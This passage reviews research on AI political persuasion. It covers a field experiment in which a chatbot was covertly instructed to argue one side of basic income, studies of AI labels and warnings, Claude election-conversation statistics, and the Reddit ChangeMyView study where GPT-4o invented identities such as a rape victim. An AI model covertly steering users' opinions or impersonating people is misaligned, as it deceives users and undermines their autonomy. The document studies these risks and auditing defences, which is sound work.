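The covert effect on attitudes is about as large as the average effect of a campaign advertisement on a candidate's favourability, and it may be zero. It was statistically significant in the preregistered test, which looked only for movement toward the chatbot's side (p = 0.025), but the two-sided interval just reaches zero. The effect on the yes/no question could not be distinguished from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the treatment did not detect an effect or show one building up. But the experiment was large enough to show that covert persuasion did far less than the open conversation, since the top of the covert effect's interval is only a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36.

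### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

One reason is that many people never encountered them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see a mention of basic income, but only a third had seen one after five weeks. They then added an economics story to the news digest and suggested economic topics on the chatbot's home page for all groups, which helped raise the covert group's share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

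Some of those mentions did not argue the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation that did by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people who had such a conversation because of the instruction:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

The published figure, calculated from unrounded data, is 0.068. The calculation assumes that the instruction influenced opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the other mentions also moved people toward that side, the persuasive conversations had an even smaller effect.

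If rarity were the only problem, these people would have shifted by about as much as those who had the open conversation (0.36 SD), and the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual average was about a fifth of that, so the arguments must also have been less effective.

They were certainly shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People in the covert group who had any persuasive conversations averaged about 2.7 over the eight weeks, so a typical total might be 150 words, scattered through discussions of other things. By contrast, the conversations that persuade people in survey experiments are long and full of facts.

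Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received more of the arguments changed their opinions more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger in the first group. This is only weak evidence that extra exposure has no effect, because if each conversation had added the same amount, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

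The effect may also have faded before the final survey. It was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation where basic income could be brought up in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. People were not assigned to these groups, so other differences between them could explain the gap, but opinions in the UK experiments also drifted back over time.

A separate test, which the researchers had not preregistered, suggests that a hidden instruction can work when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued that social media benefits mental health, and others one with a balanced view. They then paid everyone to discuss social media. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion 0.17 SD further toward its position than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference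 was 0.10 SD. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

The covert arguments also differed by side. An early draft of the instruction led the chatbot to bring up basic income four times as often when arguing for it as when arguing against it. The researchers revised the wording to close the gap, but in the experiment, people who heard arguments in favour still averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income, compared with 1.8 for those who heard arguments against. The arguments against it often began by granting its benefits. The covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents and 0.022 SD among supporters, but both estimates are imprecise. In the open conversations, supporters moved further than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 SD), so the supporters were not simply harder to persuade.

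### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Many people's views on basic income are probably not firmly set, because it gets little political attention and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also relates to everyday money and work, which were the subject of 4.5% of conversations on the study's platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Payment kept people using the chatbot, and the economic news and suggested topics created more openings for persuasion.

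Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or steer them toward biased sources. The consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Four weeks also gave participants less time to build trust than years of using the same assistant would.

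A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even in this experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was biased, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not detectably fall, though being paid may have kept them from leaving. Covert persuasion could plausibly hurt a company's business, but the experiment did not show that users would switch to another chatbot.

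### Labels, warnings and arguing back

Labeling AI-written text, a proposed safeguard, seems to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among participants who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message, 94.6% believed the label. The labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

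Studies in the survey by Noels and colleagues had more mixed results. In one, people judged arguments labeled as AI-generated to be less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. These results are compatible because people can think less of an argument and still be influenced by it.

People may be easier to persuade in a conversation when they believe they are talking to an AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many had said it had either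 no real opinion or a fixed one, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. However, people may argue back more about abortion or immigration, since few care deeply about when to exercise.

People also argue back more when they think the AI favours the other political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a ChatGPT model told to correct it truthfully. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

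Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw this one, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). Of those who saw the message, 22% abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who saw none. People who saw the message wrote more and argued more, so it did not make them lose interest in the conversation. The extra arguing could explain why their beliefs shifted less, but people who are not persuaded also have more to argue about.

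A neutral warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100 on average. They did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable additional effect.

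These results suggest that people resist a chatbot's influence when they learn about its motives, while learning only that it is an AI does little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment fits this pattern, since a label had no effect but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Costello and colleagues' warning to conspiracy believers did not detectably reduce persuasion, perhaps because people respond differently to warnings when the conversation concerns facts, as Orchinik and Rand also suggest.

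Greater resistance to persuasion is not always an improvement. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was meant to correct people's mistakes, and the message about bias left more of them mistaken. A warning would be more useful if it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, but neither study tested whether it did.

### How often people raise politics

Data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, give some idea of how often it has a chance to influence political opinions. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed figures Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Two of Anthropic's own reports from 2026, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, cover later periods.

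| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| One week in September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| One week in September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| One week in September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
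| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The April and September figures use different definitions, so they don't show a tenfold rise in political conversations over the summer. But conversations about elections did become about ten times as common between September and Election Day. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and found that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

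The share of users who discuss an election with a chatbot can be higher than the share of conversations about one. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9949⁸⁰). The true share of users is probably lower, because some people raise politics repeatedly and others never do. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise it to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

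Claude's users may also differ from other people. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

Most people who ask Claude about politics want information, and only 3% of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a chatbot's answer may influence them more.

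The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from advancing in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. This was advice about how to vote, but it was not persuasion in the usual sense of the research, because Claude was answering her question rather than pursuing a goal of its own. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, natural conversations had no detectable effect on policy opinions, but the participants had not asked the model how to vote.

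### The dispute over real-world influence

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert human persuaders in experiments. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much influence such systems have outside experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, its effects should already be visible. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending but lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent text messages from chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely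 such operations spread.

The election results are weak evidence, because many things affect an election and the advertisements may have prevented an even larger defeat. They are also weak evidence about conversations, because the AI was used to make advertisements. The reported influence operations are not a representative sample, because OpenAI can report only those it discovers.

The text-message campaign is more informative because it shows how few people choose to have the kind of conversation that the experiments study. At its response rate of 1.7%, a campaign that contacted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. According to Tadepalli, 10% to 20% of the people who replied kept the exchange going for an hour or more, which would be 170 to 340 people. Some of the others might talk for 15 minutes, like participants in the UK experiments, but most of the 100,000 would hear no argument.

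Simon likewise thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

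Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, but also argues that experiments may not bring out models' full abilities.

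The main example is a covert study that researchers in Zurich ran on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Accounts that posted replies from GPT-4o changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments for the same kind of discussion above those of only about 78% of real users. In the Reddit study, the model also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which would not be allowed in most experiments.

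The two percentages measure different things, since one is based on changed opinions and the other on quality ratings. ChangeMyView users are also unusual in asking strangers to challenge their views. The study is good evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid experiment, but it does not show that AI can get the attention of people who aren't looking for an argument.

A small effect can still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out. Suppose a quarter of voters use a chatbot that covertly favours one candidate, and it switches 1% of their votes to that candidate. That is 0.25% of all votes, and it changes the margin by half a percentage point because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This example assumes that the covert experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point is correct, but the true effect may be zero, and the researchers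 would expect a smaller effect in a high-profile election than on basic income.

A half-point change in the margin would be invisible when polls are wrong by four points, so the lack of a visible swing can count against a large effect but not a small one. Velez and colleagues suggest examining chatbots' replies instead, because covert persuasion has to appear there. Independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions regularly and check whether its answers become more one-sided. But they could miss an instruction that depends on what the chatbot knows about each user, like the one in the experiment, unless they also tested the chatbot with users who held different views.
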